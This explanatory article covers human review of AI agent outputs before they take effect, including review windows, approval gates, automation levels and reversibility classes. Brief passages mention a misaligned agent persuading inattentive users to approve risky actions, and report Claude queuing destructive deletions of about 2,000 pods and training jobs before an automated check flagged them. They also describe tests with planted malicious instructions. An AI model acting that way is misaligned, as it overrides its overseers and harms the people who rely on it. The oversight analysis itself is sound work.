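# Human review of AI output before it takes effect, and what its absence demands of alignment

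## What it means to review an output before it takes effect

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how much of their work a person can inspect before it takes effect. A programmer can read a change to a piece of software days before anyone runs it, and an office worker can read a drafted email before sending it. But a stock trade or a robot's movement may be over before anyone has looked at it. A person who sees an error in time can stop it, but if nobody can see it in time, safety depends on the system not making the error.

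Researchers have no standard name for this way of sorting AI systems. "Human in the loop" comes closest, but people use the phrase both for someone who approves every action and for someone who monitors the system and can stop it.

### Models, agents and tool calls

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Its response, called its *output*, may be an essay, a computer program, an order to buy shares or a set of coordinates for a motor.

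On its own, a model can only produce text. To do anything else, it needs other software to carry out its requests. Such a request, for example to delete a file or send a message, is a *tool call*. A model that can call tools is, roughly, an *agent*, though there is no agreed definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* instead emphasizes that an agent decides for itself how to reach a goal, in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting.

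The company's example is a claim for travel expenses. Claude transcribes each photographed receipt, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and submits the claim through the employer's system. Only the submission reaches anyone else. Until then, the work stays in the agent's workspace, which consists of files and test copies that only the agent and its user rely on. A misread receipt at that stage is just a wrong number in a draft. An output *takes effect* when it first changes something outside that workspace or reaches someone other than the reviewer.

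### One mistake in four jobs

Suppose a company gives the same model four jobs, and in each one the model writes a number ten times too large.

Suppose a company's online shop automatically refunds customers up to $50. A programmer asks an AI model to tidy up the refund code, and the new version mistakenly sets the limit at $500. The model submits its work as a proposal that shows the old lines beside the new ones. A colleague can catch the error before it takes effect between Monday afternoon, when the proposal opens, and Wednesday afternoon, when the company installs the new code on its servers. The first excessive refund may not go out until Friday, so someone who notices on Thursday can still prevent the loss, but they would be repairing a live system.

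Suppose a model in a sales office drafts a reply to a customer and quotes $12,000 for a $1,200 order. The clerk can see the figure as soon as the draft appears, but the mistake takes effect only when the clerk sends the reply and the customer receives the quote. The clerk decides how long to review the draft before sending it, and may spend an hour or three seconds.

The trading job leaves much less time for review. The model mistakenly sends an order for 10,000 shares instead of 1,000. The order reaches the exchange in a fraction of a second, sellers' orders match it, and the company owns the shares. A trader first sees the mistake in the list of completed trades.

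The model commands the robot arm to move 200 millimetres towards a rack of glass vials instead of 20. A log records the command, but the motors start before anyone could read the entry. A quick technician beside the bench might see the arm moving and hit the stop button before the glass breaks. That would be well worth doing, but it interrupts an effect that has already begun.

The *review window* is the time between an output becoming visible to a reviewer and its taking effect. In the example, it lasts two days for the code and as long as the clerk likes for the email, but in the other two jobs it is too short for a person to react. The window depends on the deployment, not on the model or the kind of output. If the company connects the model directly to its mail server, replies are sent as soon as they are written. The same email with the wrong price then has no review window, and the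 clerk finds it in the sent folder. A company can also lengthen the window by holding every large order until a trader has looked at it, though it then trades later. Whether an effect can be undone is a separate question from how long the window lasts. The shop can restore the old limit in a minute, but nobody can make the customer forget the quote.

All four jobs have counterparts in real use. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who build on its models, had Claude score each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and averaged the scores within groups of similar calls. The groups included installing bug fixes on live web applications, sending meeting reminders, trading cryptocurrency, and moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. The trading group averaged 7.7 for autonomy and the chemicals group 2.9, so the laboratory agents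 seemed to be following explicit human instructions much more closely. Anthropic cannot tell whether the trades its model orders ever happen, so some of this activity may be simulated.

By the same count, 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way". This finding is weaker than it sounds because it doesn't separate people who approved an action beforehand from people who supervised it as it happened, and that distinction is crucial in the trading and robot jobs. The company also couldn't see whether its customers added further human checks downstream.

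### Making the action wait

A review window gives someone the chance to object but doesn't require anyone to look. An *approval gate* holds the action until someone allows it. Users of Claude can choose "always allow", "needs approval" or "block" for each kind of action. In Anthropic's example, a user lets the agent read a calendar freely but requires approval before it sends an invitation. This setting follows the line between workspace and world, because reading the calendar changes nothing for anyone, whereas an invitation reaches someone's inbox.

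Gates become tiresome when a task takes dozens of actions, and Anthropic concedes that users sometimes tune the requests out. Its coding agent, Claude Code, therefore has a "Plan Mode", in which the user reads, edits and approves the whole plan before anything happens. The company finds that users mostly want to make decisions about strategy anyway. Even if that is so, a user who approves a plan has not seen the outputs that will follow from it. "Rewrite the refund code and install it" is a good plan, but the $500 limit has not been written yet when the user approves it. Approving a plan guards against a wrong approach but does little to catch a slip in carrying out the right one, unless there is another gate before installation.

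### Who carries the load

In AI research, *alignment* usually means that a system pursues what the people responsible for it intend. A misplaced zero in a customer's quote is a failure of competence, not of intention. That distinction is useful for many purposes, but it makes little difference to the customer, and a reviewer has to stop a harmful output whether it came from a slip, a misunderstood request or an aim the developers never wanted the model to have. In all these cases, what matters is how often the model produces something harmful, whatever the reason.

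When a reviewer checks outputs before they take effect, harm occurs only if the model produces a bad output and the reviewer lets it through. A model that sometimes gets the refund limit wrong can still be a useful programmer, as a junior colleague can, because somebody else reads the change. Without a reviewer, every harmful output takes effect. The *alignment burden* of a deployment is how rarely the model must produce harmful outputs, and how strong the evidence for this must be, to keep expected harm at a set level. The same model may comfortably meet the burden in the code job and fall far short of it when controlling the robot arm. This reasoning assumes that reviewers catch errors, but they do so much less reliably than it requires.

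Review also produces evidence about the model. A reviewer who spends a few minutes rejecting a bad code change prevents a loss and learns something about the model. Over a year, the rejected changes form a record of how often the model goes wrong and in what ways. A company that lets the model act unreviewed discovers errors from their consequences, so it needs good grounds for trust before it starts, such as results from simulations or an earlier period of review. Reducing review therefore means the company needs stronger evidence that the model is trustworthy, while losing an easy way to collect it.

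### Tools and agents

An early statement of the idea came from outside AI research. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a charity devoted to the dangers of advanced AI. The institute hoped to develop a theory that would guarantee good goals in a machine far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for the machine's goals, reasoning that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops. In the terms used above, the institute was accepting the largest possible alignment burden and proposing to meet it by theory alone.

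Karnofsky proposed instead to leave out the step that acts. Both kinds of system in the essay first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. A *tool* then summarises the calculation for a person, including the recommended action, its likely consequences and the other options that scored well, whereas an *agent* carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky argued that because calculation and action were separate steps in nearly all software, programmers could build even a very intelligent system to display its results without acting on them.

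Karnofsky's proposal has two safeguards: a person decides whether to act on the tool's results, and the tool has no overall aim, so it has no reason to present those results misleadingly. An approval gate on a present-day agent supplies only the first. The same model that proposes an action also describes it to the reviewer, who has no guarantee that the description is accurate or complete. A commenter on Karnofsky's post raised a related problem with the map example, arguing that drivers understand directions, but people would follow a superior intelligence's big and complicated plans, the kind they would most want it for, without really knowing why.

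Karnofsky also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to gain power ahead of rival teams. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of short-sighted greed, would be unlikely to apply a theory of good goals, and would be a problem for security measures to address. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen responded that the pressure to build agents is much more ordinary. Users want results rather than advice, just as they would rather be at their destination than have good directions to it, and people are slow to check advice.

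Branwen makes the point about speed with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps only in proportion to the time that step takes. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the program can at most double the system's speed. The temptation to remove the reviewer grows as models improve. If a model and its reviewer each need a minute for a task, dropping the reviewer doubles the speed. If a better model does the task in one second, dropping the reviewer makes the process 61 times as fast.

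Human review does not always add safety in exchange for the delay. Gwern cites "advanced chess", in which people play with help from programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later they mainly picked among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. Gwern also warns that people check less as they come to trust a tool, and that a tool's summary may leave out the drawback that matters.

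Branwen also argues that systems that can act learn and reason better, because they can choose which data to look at and which experiments to run. This is an argument against tools in Karnofsky's strict sense, but a much weaker one against review. A coding agent can get much of the benefit of acting by searching files, running tests and revising its work repeatedly inside its workspace, and still submit the finished change to a colleague before it takes effect. The argument against review is stronger where a workspace can't reproduce real conditions. A trading agent, for example, can learn how a market responds to its orders only by placing some.

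Branwen allowed that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the change, but expected the pressure to persist. Agents have since spread quickly. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*).

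Human review can continue as agents spread, and most organisations still limit what agents may do on their own, according to a survey of 1,100 technology professionals described in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026). Individual users, however, do seem to be moving in the direction Branwen predicted. Claude Code by default requires its user to approve each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience switched to fully automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work against 5% for beginners, which the company takes as a sign that they were still watching. Watching and interrupting may serve nearly as well as approving each step when the code has not left the workspace, but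 with the trade and the robot arm, the interruption comes after the output has taken effect.

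## How to classify a deployment by what can be inspected in time

We need four properties to describe how far people can check a deployment's outputs before they take effect: the length of the review window, the share of outputs that a reviewer sees, how well the reviewer can tell what those outputs will do, and what the system does if nobody answers. For example, a two-day window for reviewing a code change doesn't protect anyone if no one opens the change, or if the colleague who opens it can't tell what it will do. Much also depends on what the system does with the change if the two days pass without an answer. This set of properties doesn't come from any single published scheme, though researchers have written about each of them under other names.

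### Four properties

A review window exists only if someone who can see the output can also stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome. Without these, approval is largely a formality. If an agent asks for permission only after it has done something irreversible, there was no review window. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls such a request notification rather than control.

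How long a review window needs to be depends on what the reviewer has to read. A reviewer can easily notice in ten seconds that an order for 1,000 shares has become one for 10,000, but may need more than two days to review a change to 5,000 lines of code.

*Coverage* is the share of outputs that a reviewer sees before they take effect. If a trading firm holds each of its 500 daily orders for an hour-long review window, but its one trader has time to check only 60, coverage is 12%. The firm can catch a much larger share of errors than that if it chooses the 60 well. An order with an extra zero will usually be among the largest of the day, so a trader who checks the 60 largest may see nearly every error of that kind. This works only for errors the firm has thought of. Checking the largest orders could miss an order for the wrong company's shares, which could be any size.

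Developers of agents often select actions for review in a similar way. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that developers build around language models, describes *escalation triggers*, which make an otherwise autonomous agent stop and ask a person when it meets sensitive data, an irreversible operation or a case where its confidence is low. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends choosing decision points by risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review less well when requests come too often or under time pressure, so requiring approval for every action may make review worse.

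*Legibility* is how well a competent reviewer can tell from an output what its effect will be. It depends partly on what else the reviewer can see. For example, programmers use the command "git push" to copy their work to a shared store of code. This is routine if the store is private to the company but a leak if it is public, and the command alone may not show which it is. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second program, rather than the user, allows or blocks actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), this program now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before any code goes out. Showing a human reviewer the same information beside the command would presumably help too.

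The *default* is what happens if nobody answers. An action behind an approval gate waits, while one with a *veto window* goes ahead after a delay unless someone stops it. *Plan or not* (2014), an experiment on search and rescue with a remote robot, used both defaults. Whenever the robot finished an action, the screen beeped and gave the robot's human partner ten seconds to choose the next one. If the partner did nothing, in one version the robot carried out the next step of its own plan, which the screen had highlighted, and in the other it kept waiting.

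A waiting default sets no time limit on review, but the opportunity may pass before the reviewer decides. If a seller's offer stands for five seconds, the trader has five seconds to review the purchase under either default. If the trader doesn't respond in that time, the purchase goes through under a veto window but not under an approval gate.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises Baum and Laux's related distinction between two human roles. The process produces no output without the person *in* the loop. A person *on* the loop is outside the process but can prevent, change or override its output. An approval gate roughly corresponds to being in the loop, and a veto window to being on it.

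The four jobs from the opening example differ on all these properties:

| Job | Review window | Coverage | Legibility | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund code | Two days | Every change, if the company insists on it | High for the changed line, lower for its effects elsewhere in the program | Waits if the company requires a colleague's approval, otherwise goes ahead on Wednesday |
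| Email to a customer | As long as the clerk likes | Every reply | High, if the clerk knows what the order was worth | Waits |
| Share order | A fraction of a second | None | High: the size is a single number | Goes ahead |
| Robot arm | Practically none | None | Low: coordinates mean little without a view of the bench | Goes ahead |

The share order and the robot arm get equally little review but need different remedies. A ten-second hold on the order would help a good deal, because a trader can see at a glance that the number is wrong. It would help much less with the robot's command, since a technician can't easily tell from a row of coordinates that the arm will hit the vials. The technician would also need something like an animation of the planned movement.

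### Levels of automation

Engineers have long ranked machines by how much they do without people, and it is tempting to read such a ranking as a measure of how much people can review. The best-known scale comes from work on remote-controlled submersibles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how an operator and a computer could share control of an underwater vehicle's arms and sensors. Their scale has ten levels, which *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) lists in a later wording. In short:

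1. The person decides and does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows them down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
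9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts on its own, ignoring the person.

An approval gate sits at level 5 and a veto window at level 6, so the scale captures what happens if nobody responds, but not how long they have to respond. A shop that installs a model's code change after two days unless a colleague objects is at level 6, and so is a trading firm whose system sends each order after two seconds unless a trader presses a key. The colleague has time to read the change, run it and ask whoever wrote the old version, while the trader can at best notice a wildly wrong number. Levels 7 to 10 are equivalent for prior review, because in each of them the computer acts first. They differ in what people find out afterwards, which can help them repair damage but comes too late to prevent it.

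A simpler scale by Endsley and Kiris (1995) has the same gap. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, summarises its five levels in a report on automation in aviation. At the fourth level, "monitored AI", the system decides and acts, and the human can only veto. The summary does not specify how long the human has to do so.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the ten-level scale in 2000. They argued that a machine can take over four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. A trading program might collect prices, analyse them and choose an order with no human help, but leave a trader to send the order. Karnofsky's "tool" also automates the first three functions and leaves the last to a person. The revision therefore helps locate review, which takes place between choosing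 an action and carrying it out. But it still doesn't cover how much time separates the two, or whether anyone could make sense of the chosen action.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the single scale for a different reason. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he calls it "mind-limiting" because it implies that more automation always means less human control. He makes the same complaint about the six levels car engineers use for self-driving vehicles. Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for a high degree of both. A coding agent comes close to this when it does nearly everything itself, keeps all its work in a workspace, and then submits it to a colleague who decides whether any of it takes effect.

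For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user. They illustrate each level with the same agent and the same request, for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy:

- An *operator* does the planning and calls on the agent for help, such as a summary of a report.
- A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over its part at any time.
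- A *consultant* gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and works, but may have no way to take over directly.
- An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
- An *observer* can read a log of what the agent does and use an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as the developer's decision, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent may still have to consult its user before each action, while a weak one may run alone on a simple task. The length of the review window also depends partly on design, but it can't be inferred from the user's role. In their example of a user who is an observer, the agent writes the whole report by itself. If the user reads the report before showing it to anyone, this fully autonomous agent's final output has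 an unlimited review window. An observer of a robot arm has the same role and the same off-switch, but no review window. Low autonomy doesn't guarantee a window either, because an arm that follows explicit instructions exactly still moves before anyone can check its coordinates.

Another problem with the approver's role is that the user sees only the actions that the agent, or a rule the user set in advance, flags as consequential. Feng and colleagues point out that it may be hard for an agent to tell reliably which actions those are. They also worry that users will approve requests without reading them, and that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

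Stein, Cihon and colleagues come closer to the four properties in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*. They read the code that runs an agent, instead of watching it work, and score the agent's impact and the oversight it gets. They tried this on applications built with AutoGen, a framework for building agents. An inspector can often tell the default from the code, since a program either pauses for an answer or doesn't. Legibility is harder to assess from code because it also depends on who the reviewer is and what they know.

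### Hard cases

A chatbot's answer changes no files and sends no messages, so it isn't obvious when it takes effect. If a programmer asks for a formula and tests it before using it, the programmer is the reviewer, and the time for review lasts until the formula goes into use. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* describes a different setting, in which students put questions to an AI system and tutors read the chat records and give feedback on the answers. If the tutor is the reviewer, an answer takes effect when the student reads it, before the tutor can correct it. The student could check the answer before relying on it, but someone still learning a subject will often miss an error.

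Some answers also do harm just by being read, for example when they are cruel or encourage a delusion. Even an expert reader can't review these before they take effect. Only a filter, or another person who checks the answer before the reader sees it, can stop the harm in time.

Agents that prepare work for later review may change live systems along the way. For example, the agent rewriting the refund code might test it on real customer accounts and send out 40 refunds. Reviewers would still have two days to inspect the code change, but no chance to inspect the refunds before they went out. The classification should therefore apply to each output rather than to the whole job, because a job that ends in careful review may include tool calls that nobody could have reviewed in time.

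Anthropic describes an internal near miss of this kind. During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are small groups of programs running on a computer cluster. It also queued deletions that would have wiped out training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, whereas a colleague reading the finished work the next day would have been too late to stop them.

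For the same reason, terms such as "review after execution" can mislead. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that they oversee agents by setting limits before delegating a task, planning with the agent, watching it work, and checking the results after it has finished. The study calls this last step "post-hoc review". If the agent has only edited draft files, this review comes after execution but before anything takes effect, and it can be as protective as an approval gate. If the agent has been working on a live system, the same review can only find damage that has already happened.

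A database query usually changes nothing, but it can do harm by disclosing information. One group of tool calls in Anthropic's February 2026 sample retrieved patients' medical records and displayed them to users. Anthropic gave this group an average risk score of 4.4 out of 10, higher than the 3.6 for installing bug fixes on live web applications. Under the definition used here, the query takes effect when the record reaches someone other than the reviewer. While the result stays in the agent's workspace, a reviewer can still decide whether the user should see it.

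It is easy to misjudge where the workspace ends, though. An agent that looks up a patient's name and diagnosis on an outside search engine discloses both to the search company. A rule that lets an agent read freely, on the grounds that reading changes nothing, would allow this disclosure.

As the refund example showed, a person who approves a plan has not reviewed the steps that carry it out. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Users do seem to read plans, since they reject 39% of them but only 3% of requests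 to approve single actions.

The last case concerns legibility. The command "python cleanup.py" runs the program in the file cleanup.py. A reviewer who approves it without opening the file doesn't know what the program will do, especially if the agent wrote the file a minute earlier. Legibility is therefore low, even though the command itself is short and easy to read. To review it properly, the person has to read the script and any other scripts it runs.

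In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command outright and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which it considers practically equivalent. An agent that may run any Python program can use Python to do nearly everything it would otherwise have to ask about. Auto mode therefore suspends these broad rules while it is on, so the commands they cover go through the automated check.

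### Where deployments stood in 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 study of tool calls is the broadest evidence on how people oversee agents in practice, although it doesn't measure any of the four properties directly. Anthropic found that 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. Only 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible.

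Humans were apparently involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Neither explanation is reassuring, because errors in complex work are also likely to be harder to spot.

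These figures rest on labels that Claude assigned to each call after reading it with the surrounding instructions and conversation. Privacy rules kept the company's researchers from inspecting customers' data, but they checked Claude's labels against data they could see. Its labels of no human involvement were nearly always right, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript may contain a person's message only because the model is moderating it. The 73% is therefore an upper bound, and the true share could be much lower.

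Claude also judged each call in isolation, because the company had no reliable way to link its customers' calls into whole tasks. That makes it easy to miss harm that builds up over several steps. An agent might copy a list of customers into a file, move the file to another folder and then change who can open the folder. Each call looks minor, but together they publish the list. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that agents typically work through streams of small, low-stakes actions that can add up to severe consequences. A human reviewer who sees one request at a time can miss the combined effect too, even if every request is reviewed.

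Anthropic could follow whole sessions of Claude Code because it is Anthropic's own product. It found that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, and also interrupt the agent more often. It counted interruptions by turn, meaning the stretch of work between a human message and the next pause. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who looked away for a minute could miss one. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and few people can watch a screen attentively for that long.

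The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it appears. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common was that the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some corrections may well have prevented harm, but many interruptions evidently just helped get the work done. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and that new users have less reason to interrupt because the product makes them approve each action by default.

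That default changed on August 14, 2026, when auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans. In October the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. In this mode an automated reviewer covers most actions, and a person sees mainly the ones that it blocks and the agent can't work around. Unreviewed action had already become common by June 2026, when a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests altogether. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones for automatic approval, which Anthropic broke down by experience. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

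Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, but counting by tool call makes such actions seem rarer than they are. If an agent makes 124 edits to a draft on each job and then emails it to a customer, only 0.8% of its calls are irreversible, but every job includes one. Emailing a customer is Anthropic's own example of an irreversible action. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample gives extra weight to deployments with many calls in a row, and nearly half of all the calls came from software engineering, where long series of file edits are normal.

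A small share of actions can also account for most of the harm. If errors are equally likely in reversible and irreversible calls, the 0.8% that are irreversible cause more than half of the expected damage once an irreversible error does more than 124 times as much damage as a reversible one. If a bad edit to a draft takes a minute to fix, that threshold is equivalent to a little over two hours' work, and a wrong price sent to a customer could easily do more damage than that.

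## Which effects can be undone afterwards

Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible depends on what counts as undoing an action. If an agent emails a customer the wrong price, a clerk can soon send a correction, and the customer may accept it. But the customer has read the first email and may already have turned down another supplier because of it.

An action is *reversible* if the people responsible for it can restore the earlier state and the action has no lasting consequence for anyone else. *Compensation* is a later action, such as a correction or a refund, that makes up for an effect without restoring the earlier state.

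### Review and reversibility

Review can stop an output before it takes effect, whereas reversibility helps only afterwards. A deployment can have both protections, one of them or neither:

| | The company can restore the earlier state | The company can't restore it |
|---|---|---|
| **A person reviews the output first** | A code change on a branch, shown as a list of altered lines (a "diff") | An email that waits for a clerk's approval |
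| **Nobody reviews it first** | An automatic edit to a private file, with a saved copy of the old version | A completed payment that nobody checked |

A branch is a separate version of a program's code that nobody else depends on until someone merges it into the main version. If the reviewer misses a mistake in the changes, the team can usually restore the old code. A clerk who approves a wrong email can't undo it once it is sent, so that review needs more care. Someone can correct a file edit later even if nobody reviewed it beforehand. When a model makes a payment without review, only its own reliability protects the company from a mistake. Some products therefore require approval before actions treated as irreversible and let the rest go ahead.

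A saved copy helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Suppose an agent enters a wrong price in a shop's private price list on Monday. The shop can restore the old list that afternoon. But if it prints catalogues from the list on Tuesday and posts them to customers, restoring the file on Wednesday won't bring them back. Even a reversible action can therefore be undone only for a limited time, and the shop may not know how long it has.

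### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

- Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever is acting must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

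An action can meet some of these conditions and fail others. An activity log may contain every field of a deleted customer record, but the agent may still lack permission to restore it. A trader may persuade an exchange to cancel a mistaken trade, but the exchange decides. If an agent publishes a customer list and removes it ten minutes later, it has restored the web page, but anyone who read the list still knows what was in it.

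Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to sort tool calls into five classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Showing which code changes are ready to be saved | Act |
| R1, restorable | Meets all three conditions | Saving a set of code changes to a project's local history | Act, then tell someone |
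| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can later delete | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that may hold unsaved text | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Sending a message to people outside the company | Never act without explicit permission |

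A call with several effects takes the class of the effect that is hardest to undo, and a tool that nobody has classified counts as R4.

An action's class depends partly on preparation. An ordinary command that overwrites values in a database is classed as R4 because the old values are lost. When Waghmare and Sufi saved the old values first, they could restore them. So their rules let a company treat some R4 actions as R1 if it confirms that it has a saved copy before the agent acts. They don't allow this for disclosures or payments, because a copy of the earlier state doesn't help undo them.

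They classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. In this draft registry, 62.1% of the tools are R0 and 21.5% are R4. Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are R4. This is compatible with Anthropic's 0.8%, because Anthropic counted calls, while the registry lists each tool once however often agents use it.

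The labels are also far from settled. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools with AI assistance and rated 148. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry's, 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo, and six were lower. The disagreement was worst over R1, where Sufi kept only one of the registry's 31 tools and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. An agent may change something in R1 first and tell people later, so too lenient a label does the most harm there.

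The disagreement was partly about whether to count what outsiders might notice. The registry ignores incidental notifications. If an agent moves a meeting and the calendar automatically tells the guests, the rating depends only on whether the agent can move the meeting back. But a guest who has already rearranged a train journey is left with a lasting consequence, so the stricter ratings seem more accurate by the definition used here. The stricter ratings aren't an independent check, though. Sufi coauthored the scheme and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them. At least one proposal was plainly wrong, rating a browser search tool as having no effect when it has an option that writes the results to a file.

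Tool developers can attach hints to a tool, such as "read-only" or "destructive", but agents can't always rely on them. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints for 481 tools into their classes, 118 of the results differed from the registry's. The hints cannot express compensation, so every R2 tool was misclassified. For 20 tools, an agent relying on the hints would have acted without asking where the registry requires it to ask first.

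### Does reversibility reduce the need for approval?

If a company knows which actions it can undo, it should be able to ask people to approve fewer of them. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded runs of agents doing tasks such as airline bookings, retail orders and office work. In 949 of the runs, someone had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find. They counted the points where a gate based on their classes would have paused for approval, and compared the result with a simple rule that requires approval before any action that writes something.

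The class-based gate would have triggered 1,904 review requests in the ordinary runs, nine more than the simple rule. Adding saved copies removed one of those requests. The saved copies covered only additions to private files, which were rare in these tasks, whereas changes to customers' bookings and orders were common. Saved copies would presumably help more with a coding agent, which spends much of its time editing files.

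The class-based gate caught more attacks than the simple rule. In 29 runs the planted instructions succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful action. The simple rule would have paused 18 of these actions, and the class-based gate all 29. All 11 extra catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible disclosure once the agent had read private data. Such a visit can disclose the data in the same way as looking up a patient's name on an outside search engine. The runs were recordings, so nobody answered the requests, and the result doesn't show how many attacks a person would have stopped.

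### When undoing destroys later work

Restoring an earlier state can itself do damage if other people have been working in the meantime. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a text file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. The researchers tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit, each on four versions of the file:

- Restoring the saved copy of the whole file removed the agent's edit and erased the second writer's work every time.
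- A more cautious method restored the copy only if nobody had touched the file since the agent's edit. It left the file alone, so the later work survived, but so did the agent's mistake.
- A three-way merge compared the original file, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later one.

When the second writer had changed the same line as the agent, the merge could not separate the two edits, and a person had to sort out the file.

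The researchers found the same problem in a database. An agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the undo command deleted the table along with the row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so an automatic before-and-after comparison would have reported a perfect recovery.

A third case involved Git, which most programmers use to record the history of their code. The usual way to undo a saved change, or commit, is to move the history back one step. If a colleague had made another commit after the agent's, this removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. The fix was to check first that the latest commit was still the agent's.

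Whether an action can be undone sometimes depends on software that neither the agent nor its user thinks about. When the researchers typed a draft into a plain text box, closed the tab and reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored the draft but Safari didn't. All three lost drafts typed into an editor with formatting. No single reversibility class is therefore correct for closing a tab across all browsers and editors.

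Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to look for failures, so the experiments don't measure how often undoing goes wrong in practice. But the results suggest that an undo command becomes less useful the longer a mistake stands, because other people build on the mistake. This is a good reason to keep an agent in its own workspace, where nobody else is adding rows or changing paragraphs, even if every action it takes is reversible in principle.

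### Compensation and the saga pattern

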